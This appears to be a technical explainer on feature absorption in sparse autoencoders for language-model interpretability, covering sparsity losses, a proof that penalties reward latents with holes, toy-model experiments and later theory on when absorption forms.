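# Feature absorption: how sparsity penalties leave holes in the concepts that sparse autoencoders learn

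## Sparse autoencoders and what their latents are taken to mean

Feature absorption is a fault of sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary neural networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal state into parts that people can name. One such part may seem to detect words that begin with the letter S. It fires on many of these words and rarely on anything else, but it doesn't fire on certain S-words because a more specific part accounts for the S instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described and named the fault. How serious it is depends on what a sparse autoencoder computes and on what grounds people have for saying that one of its parts stands for a concept.

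### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation and written *a* below, and the later layers compute on that vector. A feature is a concept that the model represents, whether or not anybody has found it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. They hypothesize that each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

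A model with *n* numbers per token can store more than *n* features if their directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, because the number of such directions can grow exponentially with *n*. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature occurred. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rarer, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When they were rarer still, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

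Superposition causes interference, which is easy to compute in a small example. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, reading the activation along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the features exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions add up to the zero vector, and no method can distinguish this case from one where no feature is present. So superposition works to the extent that few features occur together, and anyone trying to recover the features from an activation has to assume that few do.

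### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt at the unpacking. It turns the activation into a much longer vector *f*, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from *f*:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and â is the rebuilt activation. The function σ sets low values to zero. In the simplest design it is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each entry of *f* belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent, and a latent fires on a token when its entry for that token is above zero.

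Shi and colleagues call an SAE's units "latents" rather than "features" because the method is supposed to establish, not assume, that the units match the model's own concepts. Researchers choose the number of latents, called the width, so it is not a count of the model's concepts. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were live.

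Training needs no labels. It adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, S(f), grows as the SAE uses more latents or activates them more strongly, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for a given training method and width, a sparser code usually gives a worse reconstruction.

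S can take several forms. The oldest in common use for language models is the L1 penalty, the sum of the entries of *f*. It gives training a smooth slope to follow, but it penalizes how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires. If two latents fire at 3 and 1, the L1 penalty is 4. Halving both reduces it to 2, though the same two latents still fire. Training therefore tends to push the strengths below their proper values, an effect known as shrinkage. Scaling the encoder down and the decoder up would also cut the penalty without changing anything else, so researchers usually hold each column of the decoder at length 1.

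An L0 penalty counts the latents that fire, so it is 2 in both of the cases above. (L0 averaged over tokens is also the standard measure of sparsity for any SAE, however it was trained.) A tiny change in a weight almost never changes the count, so ordinary gradient-based training gets no signal from it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this with JumpReLU, an activation function that gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass unchanged. Moving a threshold slightly does change the average loss over many tokens, and they estimate this change from the tokens whose values are close to the threshold.

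The TopK design drops the penalty term. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the encoder keeps the *k* largest entries for each token and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 directly and leaves reconstruction error as the main loss. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the *n* × *k* largest entries across a batch of *n* tokens, so one token may use more latents than another. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.

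These last two designs have no λ, but their latents are still under the pressure that λ exerts. Under a budget of *k*, a latent that fires takes a place that another latent could have used to reduce the error. "Sparsity penalty", used broadly, covers both this kind of budget and an explicit λ term.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two equations, with JumpReLU and an L0 penalty, for a set of SAEs on the Qwen3 language models. The SAEs for the smallest of these models have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with a target of 80 or 160 active latents per token. With 65,000 latents and a target of 80, roughly one latent in 800 is active on a given token.

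### Two roles in one latent

Every latent has a row in the encoder and a column in the decoder. The row is a classifier. To determine whether the latent fires and how strongly, the SAE takes the dot product of the row and the activation, adds an offset and compares the result with a threshold. The column is a direction that the SAE multiplies by the firing strength and adds to the reconstruction when the latent fires.

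The equations don't require a latent's encoder row and decoder column to match. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions *x* and *y*, each of length 1, and a latent has decoder column *x* but encoder row *x* − *y*. When only the first feature is present, the encoder computes (x − y)·x = 1, and the latent fires. When both are present, it computes (x − y)·(x + y) = 0, and the latent doesn't fire. The latent therefore detects the first feature only when the second is absent, though someone who inspected only the decoder would think it was a clean latent for the first feature.

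A difference between row and column does not prove a fault, however. Where feature directions overlap, a good encoder has to discount interference from neighbouring features, and a readout direction that differs from the feature's own direction can do this better than one that copies it. The difference is suspicious when it switches the latent off on inputs where its concept is clearly present.

### How a latent gets its name

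The latents of a trained SAE are numbered but not labeled. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to interpret a latent, either by finding the inputs on which it fires most strongly or by intervening on the model along its decoder direction. The first is much easier. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, sorts the tokens by how strongly the latent fires, then reads the top examples and writes down what they have in common. A language model can also do the reading.

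*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application of the method, mentions the ambition of listing all of a model's features so that people could rule out dangerous behaviour such as deception. That guarantee would require the latent labelled "deception" to fire whenever the model represents deception, in addition to being correct when it fires.

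Precision and recall are the standard names for the two requirements. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct; recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. Imagine 10,000 tokens, 100 of which carry the concept in the label, and a latent that fires 80 times and is right each time:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latent fires | 80 | 0 |
| Latent silent | 20 | 9,900 |

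Precision is 80/80, or 100%, and recall is 80/100, or 80%. (Researchers often combine the two into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 0.89 here.) A person who reads the latent's twenty strongest examples will find that all of them are correct, as are the next sixty. The list contains only tokens on which the latent fired, so reading further will never reveal the 20 cases it missed.

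The top of the list is a weak check even on precision, because it leaves out weaker activations, where errors may be more common. People are also good at finding patterns. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators looked at the top sentences for 25 coordinates of the model's vectors and saw a pattern in 80% of the sets. The figure was 82% for randomly drawn directions and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. The experiment did not involve SAE latents, so it does not measure how many SAE labels are wrong, but it shows that a convincing label proves little by itself. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, accordingly class a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence and ask for predictions on unseen cases, both positive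 and negative.

Recall has had less attention than precision. Chanin and colleagues found in 2024 that most work looked at the examples that activate a latent most strongly, and that the more careful work measured only precision. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tries to fill this gap by having a language model write new texts similar to those on which a latent fires, then measuring the share of new texts that also make it fire. Some latents that looked perfectly interpretable scored only moderately or poorly. Because the new texts imitate cases that the latent already catches, the test may never include a kind of case that the latent always misses.

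### Probes and ablation

Counting the cases a latent misses properly requires labels that do not depend on the latent. For spelling, the labels come from the text. They do not show whether the *model* represents the information at that layer, so researchers usually test for this with a linear probe, a linear classifier (typically logistic regression) trained on labelled activations. If a probe can detect "starts with S" from a token's activation but the S latent does not activate on that token, then the information was available in linear form and the latent missed it.

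A successful probe shows that a property is readable, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues note that many properties are linearly readable even from networks with random weights. A probe's failure also doesn't show that a property is absent. For example, if two rare, independent features sit at opposite ends of a single dimension, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each, while a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

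Ablation speaks to use. The researcher sets one latent to zero, lets the model run on and measures how its output changes, for example how much less likely the correct answer becomes. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress a detail of the procedure. If one feeds the model the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation, the effect of the missing latent gets mixed up with the effect of all the reconstruction errors. The remedy is to keep the original activation and subtract only what latent *i* wrote:

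a′ = a − f_i d_i

where f_i is the latent's firing strength and d_i its decoder column. A large effect is then good evidence that what the latent wrote matters to the output in that setting. A small effect is harder to read, since the model may have a second route to the same answer.

### Parents, children and splitting

Features are often nested. Two features are parent and child when the child is present only if the parent is. For example, a token for the English word "dog" also starts with D, and a passage about algebra is also about mathematics. The parent is therefore present at least as often as the child, and usually far more often.

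Nesting shows up when researchers widen an SAE. One latent in a narrow SAE may become several recognisable, more specific latents in a wider one, which is called feature splitting. For example, a mathematics latent may split into one for algebra and one for geometry. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model by Google, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". Each has poor recall for the label "starts with L". But Chanin and colleagues see little harm in this, because each latent has an obvious better label and anyone who wants the general concept can combine the two.

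One should be slow to conclude that the finer latents are finer concepts of the model. Shi and colleagues report a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, where a randomly constructed SAE with 1,000 latents reached a lower combined loss than the best SAE with two, over a wide range of penalty weights. The loss can reward splitting when there is nothing to split. (Too few latents bring a different trouble, feature hedging, in which one latent mixes several correlated features.)

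When a feature splits, every case still has a latent whose label fits it. In absorption, a latent may seem to mean "starts with S" yet not fire on "short", and no sensible narrower label describes where it does fire. A hole is a set of inputs on which a latent does not fire although its apparent concept is present. The activation may still contain the concept, and so may the reconstruction if another latent adds the concept's direction to it.

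## Why a sparsity penalty rewards a latent that skips cases

Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". On the token "short", it could activate both. But it could also add the S direction to the "short" latent's decoder column and leave the S latent off, which gives the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of two. Every "short" token starts with S, so the "short" latent never adds the S direction to a token that doesn't start with S. In absorption, the latent for the specific concept (the child) carries the direction of the general one (the parent), and the parent's latent stays off on the child.

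The first version of the absorption paper proposed the link with sparsity as a hypothesis. A forum post, *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, then gave a short proof, using "animal" as the parent and "elephant" as the child. The revised paper, which Chanin and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, includes the same argument in an appendix.

### The proof

Let *x* be the direction of the parent feature and *y* the direction of the child. The two are perpendicular and have length 1. An activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each at strength 1, and the child never occurs without the parent. The SAE uses a ReLU and has no offsets, and its other latents handle all other features without interfering. One number, δ, sets the amount of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full):

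| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | x − δy | x |
| Child's latent | y | y + δx |

At δ = 0, each latent's encoder row and decoder column both match its feature. At δ = 1, the parent's latent has encoder row x − y and decoder column x, the same as the mismatched latent described earlier.

Only three inputs can occur. If neither feature is present, both latents stay at zero and so does the reconstruction. If the parent is present alone, its latent computes (x − δy)·x = 1 and the child's latent computes y·x = 0, so the reconstruction is *x*, as it should be. If both are present, the parent's latent computes

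(x − δy)·(x + y) = 1 − δ

and the child's latent computes y·(x + y) = 1. The decoder then adds up what the two latents write:

(1 − δ)x + (y + δx) = x + y

The δ terms cancel because the child's latent adds whatever the parent's latent leaves out, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1.

The L1 penalty, however, does depend on δ. The sum of the firing strengths is 1 when the parent is alone and (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ when the child is there too. If p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the parent is, the average cost is

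p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The sparsity penalty has slope −p₁₁ in δ. As long as the child ever occurs, the penalty therefore falls as absorption increases and is lowest at δ = 1. Reconstruction error doesn't increase with δ, so within this family of solutions, δ = 1 is optimal for any penalty weight λ above zero.

A short calculation, which the paper doesn't include, suggests that training can get from δ = 0 to the lower loss at δ = 1 without the loss rising along the way. Suppose the encoder and the decoder have separate amounts of absorption, α and β, so that the parent's encoder row is x − αy and the child's decoder column is y + βx. When both features are present, the squared error is (α − β)² and the L1 norm is 2 − α. Starting from α = β = 0 with λ = 0.1, raising α to 0.05 lowers the penalty by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and raises the error by only 0.05² = 0.0025. Raising β to 0.05 then removes that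 error, and α can be raised again. Each small step lowers the loss because the penalty falls in proportion to the size of the step, while the error grows only with its square.

The argument needs an encoder row and a decoder column that can differ. (Researchers have tried forcing the two to be equal, one of the remedies that a later section takes up.)

### How large the hole is

The toy model in the same paper supplies numbers. The parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. So p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, and the average L1 cost is

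0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 without absorption,

0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25 with full absorption.

The sparsity penalty for these two features falls by a sixth, but the parent's latent fires on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent, so its recall is 80%. Its precision is still 100%, and its decoder column is still exactly *x*. A researcher who read its top examples, or compared its decoder column with the true direction, would find nothing wrong.

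If any firing above zero counts as a hit, recall stays at 100% until δ reaches 1, when it drops to 80%. At δ = 0.9, for example, the parent's latent still fires on child inputs, at a strength of 0.1.

Absorbing a more frequent child leaves a larger hole in the parent but also reduces the sparsity penalty more. If a child accounts for 1% of the parent's occurrences, the hole is 1%, and the penalty reduction that drives the absorption is correspondingly small. But a concept such as "starts with S" has many children, one for each S-word that has its own latent, and each absorbed child lowers the parent's recall by its share of the occurrences.

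### What changes with unit-length decoders

The proof leaves out the usual constraint that each decoder column has length 1. Its column for the child, y + δx, has length √(1 + δ²), which grows from 1 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Some of the apparent reduction in the sparsity penalty might therefore come from the longer column rather than from absorption.

The check takes a few lines, and the arithmetic here is not from the paper. Divide the child's decoder column by √(1 + δ²) to bring it back to length 1, and multiply its encoder row by the same factor so that the reconstruction stays perfect. The child's latent now fires at √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, and the L1 cost of an input with both features is

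(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

| δ | Parent's latent | Child's latent | L1 cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The penalty still falls throughout, but it ends at 1.41 instead of 1. In the toy model, the average penalty drops from 0.30 to about 0.27, a reduction of roughly 10%, compared with 17% in the proof's version. The proof is therefore right that absorption lowers the penalty, but it overstates by how much.

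The unit-length version also shows that no perfect reconstruction can have a lower sparsity penalty than full absorption on these inputs. Chanin and colleagues prove this only within a single family of solutions. When columns have length 1 and firing strengths can't be negative, the strengths in a perfect reconstruction must add up to at least the length of the activation, because no route between two points is shorter than the straight line. The length of *x* is 1 and the length of *x* + *y* is √2, or about 1.41. Under full absorption, the strengths add up to exactly these lengths.

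The reduction in the penalty doesn't require the two directions to be at right angles either. If they overlap with a cosine of 0.1, as they might in superposition, the penalty for the combined input is its straight-line length, √2.2, or about 1.48, which is still well below 2. This calculation doesn't account for interference from hundreds of other features present at the same time, which the proof assumes is absent.

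An L1 penalty favours latents that point at the *inputs* that occur, which need not be the features that compose them. If a child feature *y* occurs only with its parent *x*, the only nonzero inputs are *x* and *x* + *y*, so two latents can point at both. If the features are independent, *y* also occurs alone. Two latents can't point at all three inputs, and among the pairs that can reconstruct all three perfectly, the features themselves have the lowest L1 penalty.

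### Four features and four latents

Chanin and colleagues tested both cases by training SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each, always at strength 1. They then trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations.

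When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each and both encoder and decoder correct. Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, without changing feature 1's overall frequency of 5%. The latent for feature 0 now fired only when feature 0 was present and feature 1 was absent, though its decoder column was still a clean copy of feature 0. The latent for feature 1 fired at the right times, but its decoder column was now the sum of features 0 and 1. The SAE again recovered features 2 and 3, which were still independent, as cleanly as before.

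The comparison is well controlled, because the SAE had enough latents, the feature directions didn't overlap, the data were plentiful and the feature frequencies were the same in both runs. Features 0 and 1 would have occurred together by chance on about 1.25% of inputs even in the independent run, so occasional co-occurrence doesn't explain the absorption. The hierarchical run removed the inputs where feature 1 occurs without feature 0, which are the ones where an absorbing latent would wrongly add feature 0 to the reconstruction. A second toy model, in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, also produced absorption in ordinary SAEs, though it was designed to.

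The clean result for independent features came from an SAE with as many latents as features, and it doesn't always hold when there are extra latents. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up by the same group, describes a run with four independent features, each present on 20% of inputs, and an SAE with eight latents. Ideally, four of the latents would have gone unused. Two of the extra latents did, and a third duplicated another latent. The fourth represented features 0 and 1 together, and when both were present it fired in place of their separate latents.

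These data had no hierarchy. Features 0 and 1 occurred together on about 4% of inputs, which was enough for a spare latent to specialise in that combination. The geometric account predicts this, since a third latent can point at *x* + *y* while two others keep pointing at *x* and *y*. It would also predict a combined latent for every other pair if spare latents were available, but the SAE used only one of its four spares this way. Training evidently doesn't find every available reduction in the sparsity penalty. Hierarchy is therefore sufficient but not necessary for holes of this kind in a small toy model. With hierarchy, the hole appears even when there are no spare latents.

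*Broken Latents* also describes an SAE with a single latent, trained on a parent with two children and one unrelated feature. The latent learned a mixture of the parent and both children, rather than the parent with holes for the children, and its encoder row leaned towards the children. This is closer to feature hedging than to absorption, which can only leave a hole if the SAE has a latent to spare for the child.

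### Partial absorption

A strength of exactly 1 every time is unrealistic, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. In a language model, a feature is presumably stronger in some contexts than in others. They therefore repeated the hierarchical experiment and let the strength of the parent vary around 1. These are some of the readings from the trained SAE:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
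|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The parent's latent still fires on most of the child inputs shown, but much more weakly than it should. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

A single value of δ, 0.78 in the unit-length version, reproduces nearly the whole table. This fit is not in the paper. With this value, the child's latent should fire at √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27, and the parent's latent should fire at the parent's strength minus 0.78, or at zero if that is negative. The parent's latent should therefore fire at 0.22 in the second row, 0.12 in the third and zero in the last, which matches the readings.

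In the fit, whenever the child is present, its latent adds a fixed 0.78 of the parent's direction, whatever the parent's actual strength. When the parent is at 0.90, the parent's own latent adds the missing 0.12. When the parent is at 0.75, the child's latent adds slightly too much. The parent's latent can't subtract the excess, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so it stays off and a small error remains.

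That one-sidedness probably explains why δ settled at 0.78 and not at 1. Under full absorption, the child's latent would add too much of the parent's direction whenever the parent's strength fell below 1, and no other latent would correct it. With δ below the typical strength, most inputs need a small addition, which the parent's latent can supply. The L1 penalty is then slightly higher than under full absorption. For the combined input at strength 1, it is 0.22 + 1.27 = 1.49, compared with 1.41 for full absorption and 2 for no absorption.

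Whether a recall test detects partial absorption depends on its threshold. If any firing counts as a hit, the test records full recall on the second and third rows, even though the latent fires at about a fifth or less of the parent's true strength. With a threshold of, say, 0.3, the same inputs count as misses. Researchers usually sort examples by firing strength, so these inputs also end up near the bottom of the list, where few people look.

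In another run, Chanin and colleagues relaxed the strict hierarchy so that 95% of the child's occurrences were with the parent and 5% were without it. All strengths were again exactly 1. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present. The child's latent fired at 1.05 with the parent and at 0.95 without it.

All of these readings fit δ = 0.33, again by a calculation that isn't in the paper. The parent's latent should fire at 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 and the child's at √(1 + 0.33²) = 1.05. When the child appears alone, the SAE can't match it exactly, because the child's decoder column now contains some of the parent. The closest match has the child's latent firing at 1/1.05 = 0.95, which leaves a squared error of about 0.10 and a false trace of the parent in the reconstruction.

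Exceptions to the hierarchy mean that absorption adds reconstruction error, but an exception rate of 5% didn't prevent it. If the child sometimes occurs alone, the error on those inputs grows with the square of δ, while the reduction in loss on other inputs grows in proportion to δ. A small amount of absorption therefore always lowers the total loss, as the first small step did in the proof. The amount of absorption depends on λ and on how often the exceptions occur, and for independent features under a weak penalty it can be too small to notice. This matters for language models, where few concepts nest as perfectly as "short" and "starts with S".

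### Why a fixed budget has the same effect

The proof is about the L1 penalty, which many newer SAEs no longer use. It might seem that they escape the problem.

A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't reward partial absorption. When both features are present, two latents are active for any δ below 1, and only one is active at δ = 1. Full absorption lowers the penalty by as much as before, and in the toy model the average count falls from 0.30 to 0.25. With a learned threshold, as in JumpReLU, the parent's latent can turn off at a somewhat smaller δ, as soon as its input on child tokens drops below the threshold.

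A fixed budget of active latents also rewards absorption, but through better reconstruction rather than the lower penalty that L1 gives. The training loss in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* consists of the reconstruction error and an auxiliary term, with no sparsity penalty. Suppose the budget allows two latents for a token on which three features are present: a parent, its child and an unrelated feature *z*. An SAE with one clean latent per feature has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1 if the feature directions are perpendicular and of length 1. An SAE with absorption uses one latent for both parent and child and the other for *z*, so its error is zero.

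Chanin and colleagues tested this with a larger toy model of 12 perpendicular features, because a budget is hard to set sensibly when there are only four. Ten of the features were independent, each present on 15% of inputs. The parent was present on 40%, and the child on 60% of those, or 24% overall. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with a budget of two latents per input and found a clear absorption pattern in the latents for the parent and the child. (The caption to their plot gives the budget as 12. That would let a latent fire for every feature at once and so would put no pressure on the SAE, which makes the 2 in the text the plausible figure.)

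The choice of two turns out to put the budget right between the two solutions. On average, an input contains

10 × 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14 features.

An SAE with one clean latent for each feature would need an average of 2.14 active latents per input. BatchTopK allows an average of only 2 across a batch, so this SAE would have to omit about 0.14 features per input. Full absorption saves one latent on the 24% of inputs with the child feature, which lowers the average to 1.90. Because the limit applies to the batch average and not to each input, the SAE can then reconstruct everything.

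In the same example, a budget of three would let both solutions reconstruct the data perfectly, so the loss would no longer favour absorption. An L1 penalty would still favour it, because every firing adds to the penalty even when the latent has no other use. *HiPACE* (2026), a theoretical and experimental study of absorption, also cautions that a sparsity penalty isn't equivalent to a hard limit on firing. The distinction matters little in practice, because SAEs for language models never reconstruct activations perfectly, so a latent that absorption frees can nearly always reduce some of the remaining error.

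*Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* extends the expectation of absorption to every common design that depends on sparsity, including transcoders, which predict a model component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which cover several layers at once. The proof doesn't cover most of these designs, so the expectation for them is an inference from the incentive they share.

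### A larger toy model without absorption

Training may not find a solution even if it has a lower loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) looked for merging of parent and child in a much more crowded toy model, with 256 features in 64 dimensions. He arranged the features in 128 pairs and turned a chosen share of the pairs, from none to all, into parent and child. In the runs with no nesting, about eight features were present at once. The SAEs had a ReLU and an L1 penalty, as in the proof.

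None of 200 training runs recovered the full set of features, and none produced a latent that met Plascencia's definition of a merger. The outcome was the same in a further 3,300 runs, which used the small random batches normally used in training and covered every planned combination of nesting, penalty and width. Reconstruction in the first 200 runs was nearly perfect, but even in the best setting, fewer than 4% of the features, on average, had their own latent pointing in nearly the same direction. He calls this a diffuse phase. Doubling the length of training in one setting changed almost nothing, and the share of nested pairs had little effect.

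This seems hard to reconcile with the proof, especially because Plascencia reports that a mathematical result for two nested features agrees with it. In that result, the best possible dictionary has one column along the parent and one along the sum of parent and child. But the result assumes an ideal code for every input, whereas an SAE has to compute its code in a single encoder step. Plascencia leaves open whether the difference comes from the encoder, the larger number of features, the limited data or the path of training.

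His strict definition of a merger can't be the main explanation. It requires a latent's column to have a cosine of at most 0.9 with each of the two features. Full absorption meets this requirement, with a cosine of 0.71, but the partial absorption in the 95% experiment would not, because at δ = 0.33 the child's column still has a cosine of 0.95 with the child. Even a looser definition would have had few clean parents and children to examine, because most latents in the diffuse phase didn't closely resemble any single feature.

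The density of the codes is more informative. Between 23% and 48% of the latents fired on a typical input, 10 to 28 times the proportion of features that were present. In the Qwen3 SAE mentioned earlier, about one latent in 800 fired. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, and these SAEs had hardly begun to reduce it. They failed before they had learned latents clean enough to have holes, so their failure provides little evidence about SAEs that do reach a sparse code.

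The design also meant that absorption could reduce the sparsity penalty only slightly. A nested child was present on one input in 1,024, or about 256 of the 262,144 training samples, and its parent on one in 32. The child therefore accompanied its parent one time in 32, compared with one in five in the four-feature experiment. Nesting a pair in Plascencia's design also makes the child 32 times rarer, so his runs can't separate the effect of the hierarchy from the effect of rarity.

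## What theory predicts about when holes form

The two-feature proof shows that absorption lowers the loss when a child always occurs with its parent. It doesn't show whether a clean pair of latents could survive in a dictionary with thousands of others, whether training ends at the absorbed solution, or how the outcome depends on the SAE's width and the strength of the penalty. Several theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 bear on these questions, but they analyse different losses and don't all define "absorption" the same way, so their results can't simply be combined.

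### No nested latents at the optimum

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) gives the most direct generalisation. It keeps the L1 penalty and the unit-length decoder columns but drops the encoder, so the firing strengths on each input can take whatever non-negative values minimise the loss. It then derives a condition that any dictionary must meet if no small change to it can lower the loss.

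For two latents, the condition is that −cos θ must lie within the range of the child's normalized firing strengths on inputs where the parent's latent is silent. Here θ is the angle between the two decoder columns, and the normalized firing strength is the child's firing strength minus its average over all inputs, divided by that average. It equals −1 whenever the child's latent is silent.

Suppose the child's latent fires at strength 1 on 5% of inputs, so its mean is 0.05. Its deviation from the mean, divided by the mean, is −1 when it is silent and (1 − 0.05)/0.05 = 19 when it fires. If the two latents fire independently, both values occur while the parent's latent is silent, and the range from −1 to 19 contains −cos θ for every angle θ. If the child's latent fires only when the parent's does, the only value is −1, so cos θ must be 1 and the two columns must be identical.

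An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a latent that fires only when another latent fires. This holds for any number of other latents and any angle between parent and child. Dorrell describes absorption and splitting as two ways to satisfy this condition. Splitting replaces the "dog" latent with one for each breed, while absorption keeps a "dog" latent that fires only for dogs without a latent of their own. In both cases the latents no longer overlap, but the L1 loss doesn't measure whether a person can label them.

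The condition is also consistent with the partial absorption in the toy models of Chanin and colleagues. If every strength were exactly 1, a child's latent that fired only alongside a weakened parent's latent would still violate the condition. In their runs, however, the child's latent sometimes fired without the parent's, which is enough to satisfy it.

Dorrell checked an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. He found no violations among the about 14 million ordered pairs formed by 3,700 sufficiently active latents. He then ran the same SAE on material it was not trained for. English Wikipedia still produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Activations from other layers produced more violations the further they were from layer 8. Many of the violating pairs were nested. For example, a latent for French loan words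 fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a more specific grammatical latent was.

This is good evidence that the condition describes something about trained SAEs, but weak evidence about holes. By the arithmetic above, the condition holds for any angle if the child's latent fires alone on a single token with at least twice its average strength. This is easy to meet because the average includes all the tokens on which the latent doesn't fire. An SAE can also satisfy the condition because its latents were never nested. And the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

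The theory also covers concepts that have no latent. If a dictionary has a "dog" latent but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" column includes some of the labrador direction, even when the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular. The one-latent experiment in *Broken Latents* produced the same kind of mixture.

### Where training can get stuck

A result about optimal dictionaries does not describe how training proceeds. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) instead study the shape of the loss, treating SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders together, in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

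If features are rare enough, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one, so the analysis replaces the full loss with a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors for each feature on its own. It then fixes the activation pattern, meaning the list of which features switch on which latents. Within one pattern, the encoder is linear and the loss is biconvex, which means it is bowl-shaped in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed. This does not hold across patterns, so the loss as a whole is only *piecewise* biconvex.

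A biconvex loss need not be convex. For example, with one feature and one latent, let the loss be (1 − de)², where *e* is the encoder weight and *d* is the decoder weight. With either weight fixed, the loss is a parabola in the other (or flat, if the fixed weight is zero). But (d, e) = (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss, while the point halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of about 0.32. A convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both endpoints, so this one isn't convex in the two weights together.

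A partial minimum is a point where, within the current pattern, neither changing only the encoder nor changing only the decoder lowers the loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent fires for both features and outputs their average, and the other is dead. Each feature is rebuilt with a squared error of ½, for a total of 1, although a separate latent for each feature would bring the total to zero. They prove that every achievable pattern that assigns each feature to exactly one latent, with at least one latent shared by several features, has a partial minimum with a loss above zero.

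Their Theorem 3.8 applies this to hierarchies. Suppose one latent fires for four dog breeds: Border Collie, Golden Retriever, Husky and German Shepherd. The theorem states that another achievable pattern exists in which one breed has a latent to itself and the original latent fires only for the other three. The proof builds it directly:

1. Find the breed to which the "dog" latent responds most weakly, say Border Collie.
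2. Shrink the latent's encoder row and adjust the firing threshold until Border Collie falls just below it and the other three stay above.
3. Add a latent whose encoder row points along the Border Collie direction, scaled so that only Border Collie reaches the threshold.

The new pattern still assigns each breed to one latent, so by the earlier result, it has a partial minimum. The "dog" latent now has a hole at Border Collie.

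The theorem shows only that training can end there. Tang and colleagues list the lack of convergence guarantees among their limitations. Training can also escape a partial minimum, because gradient descent changes the encoder and decoder together. In the one-latent example above, d = e = 0 is a partial minimum with a loss of 1, but raising both weights by a small amount lowers the loss.

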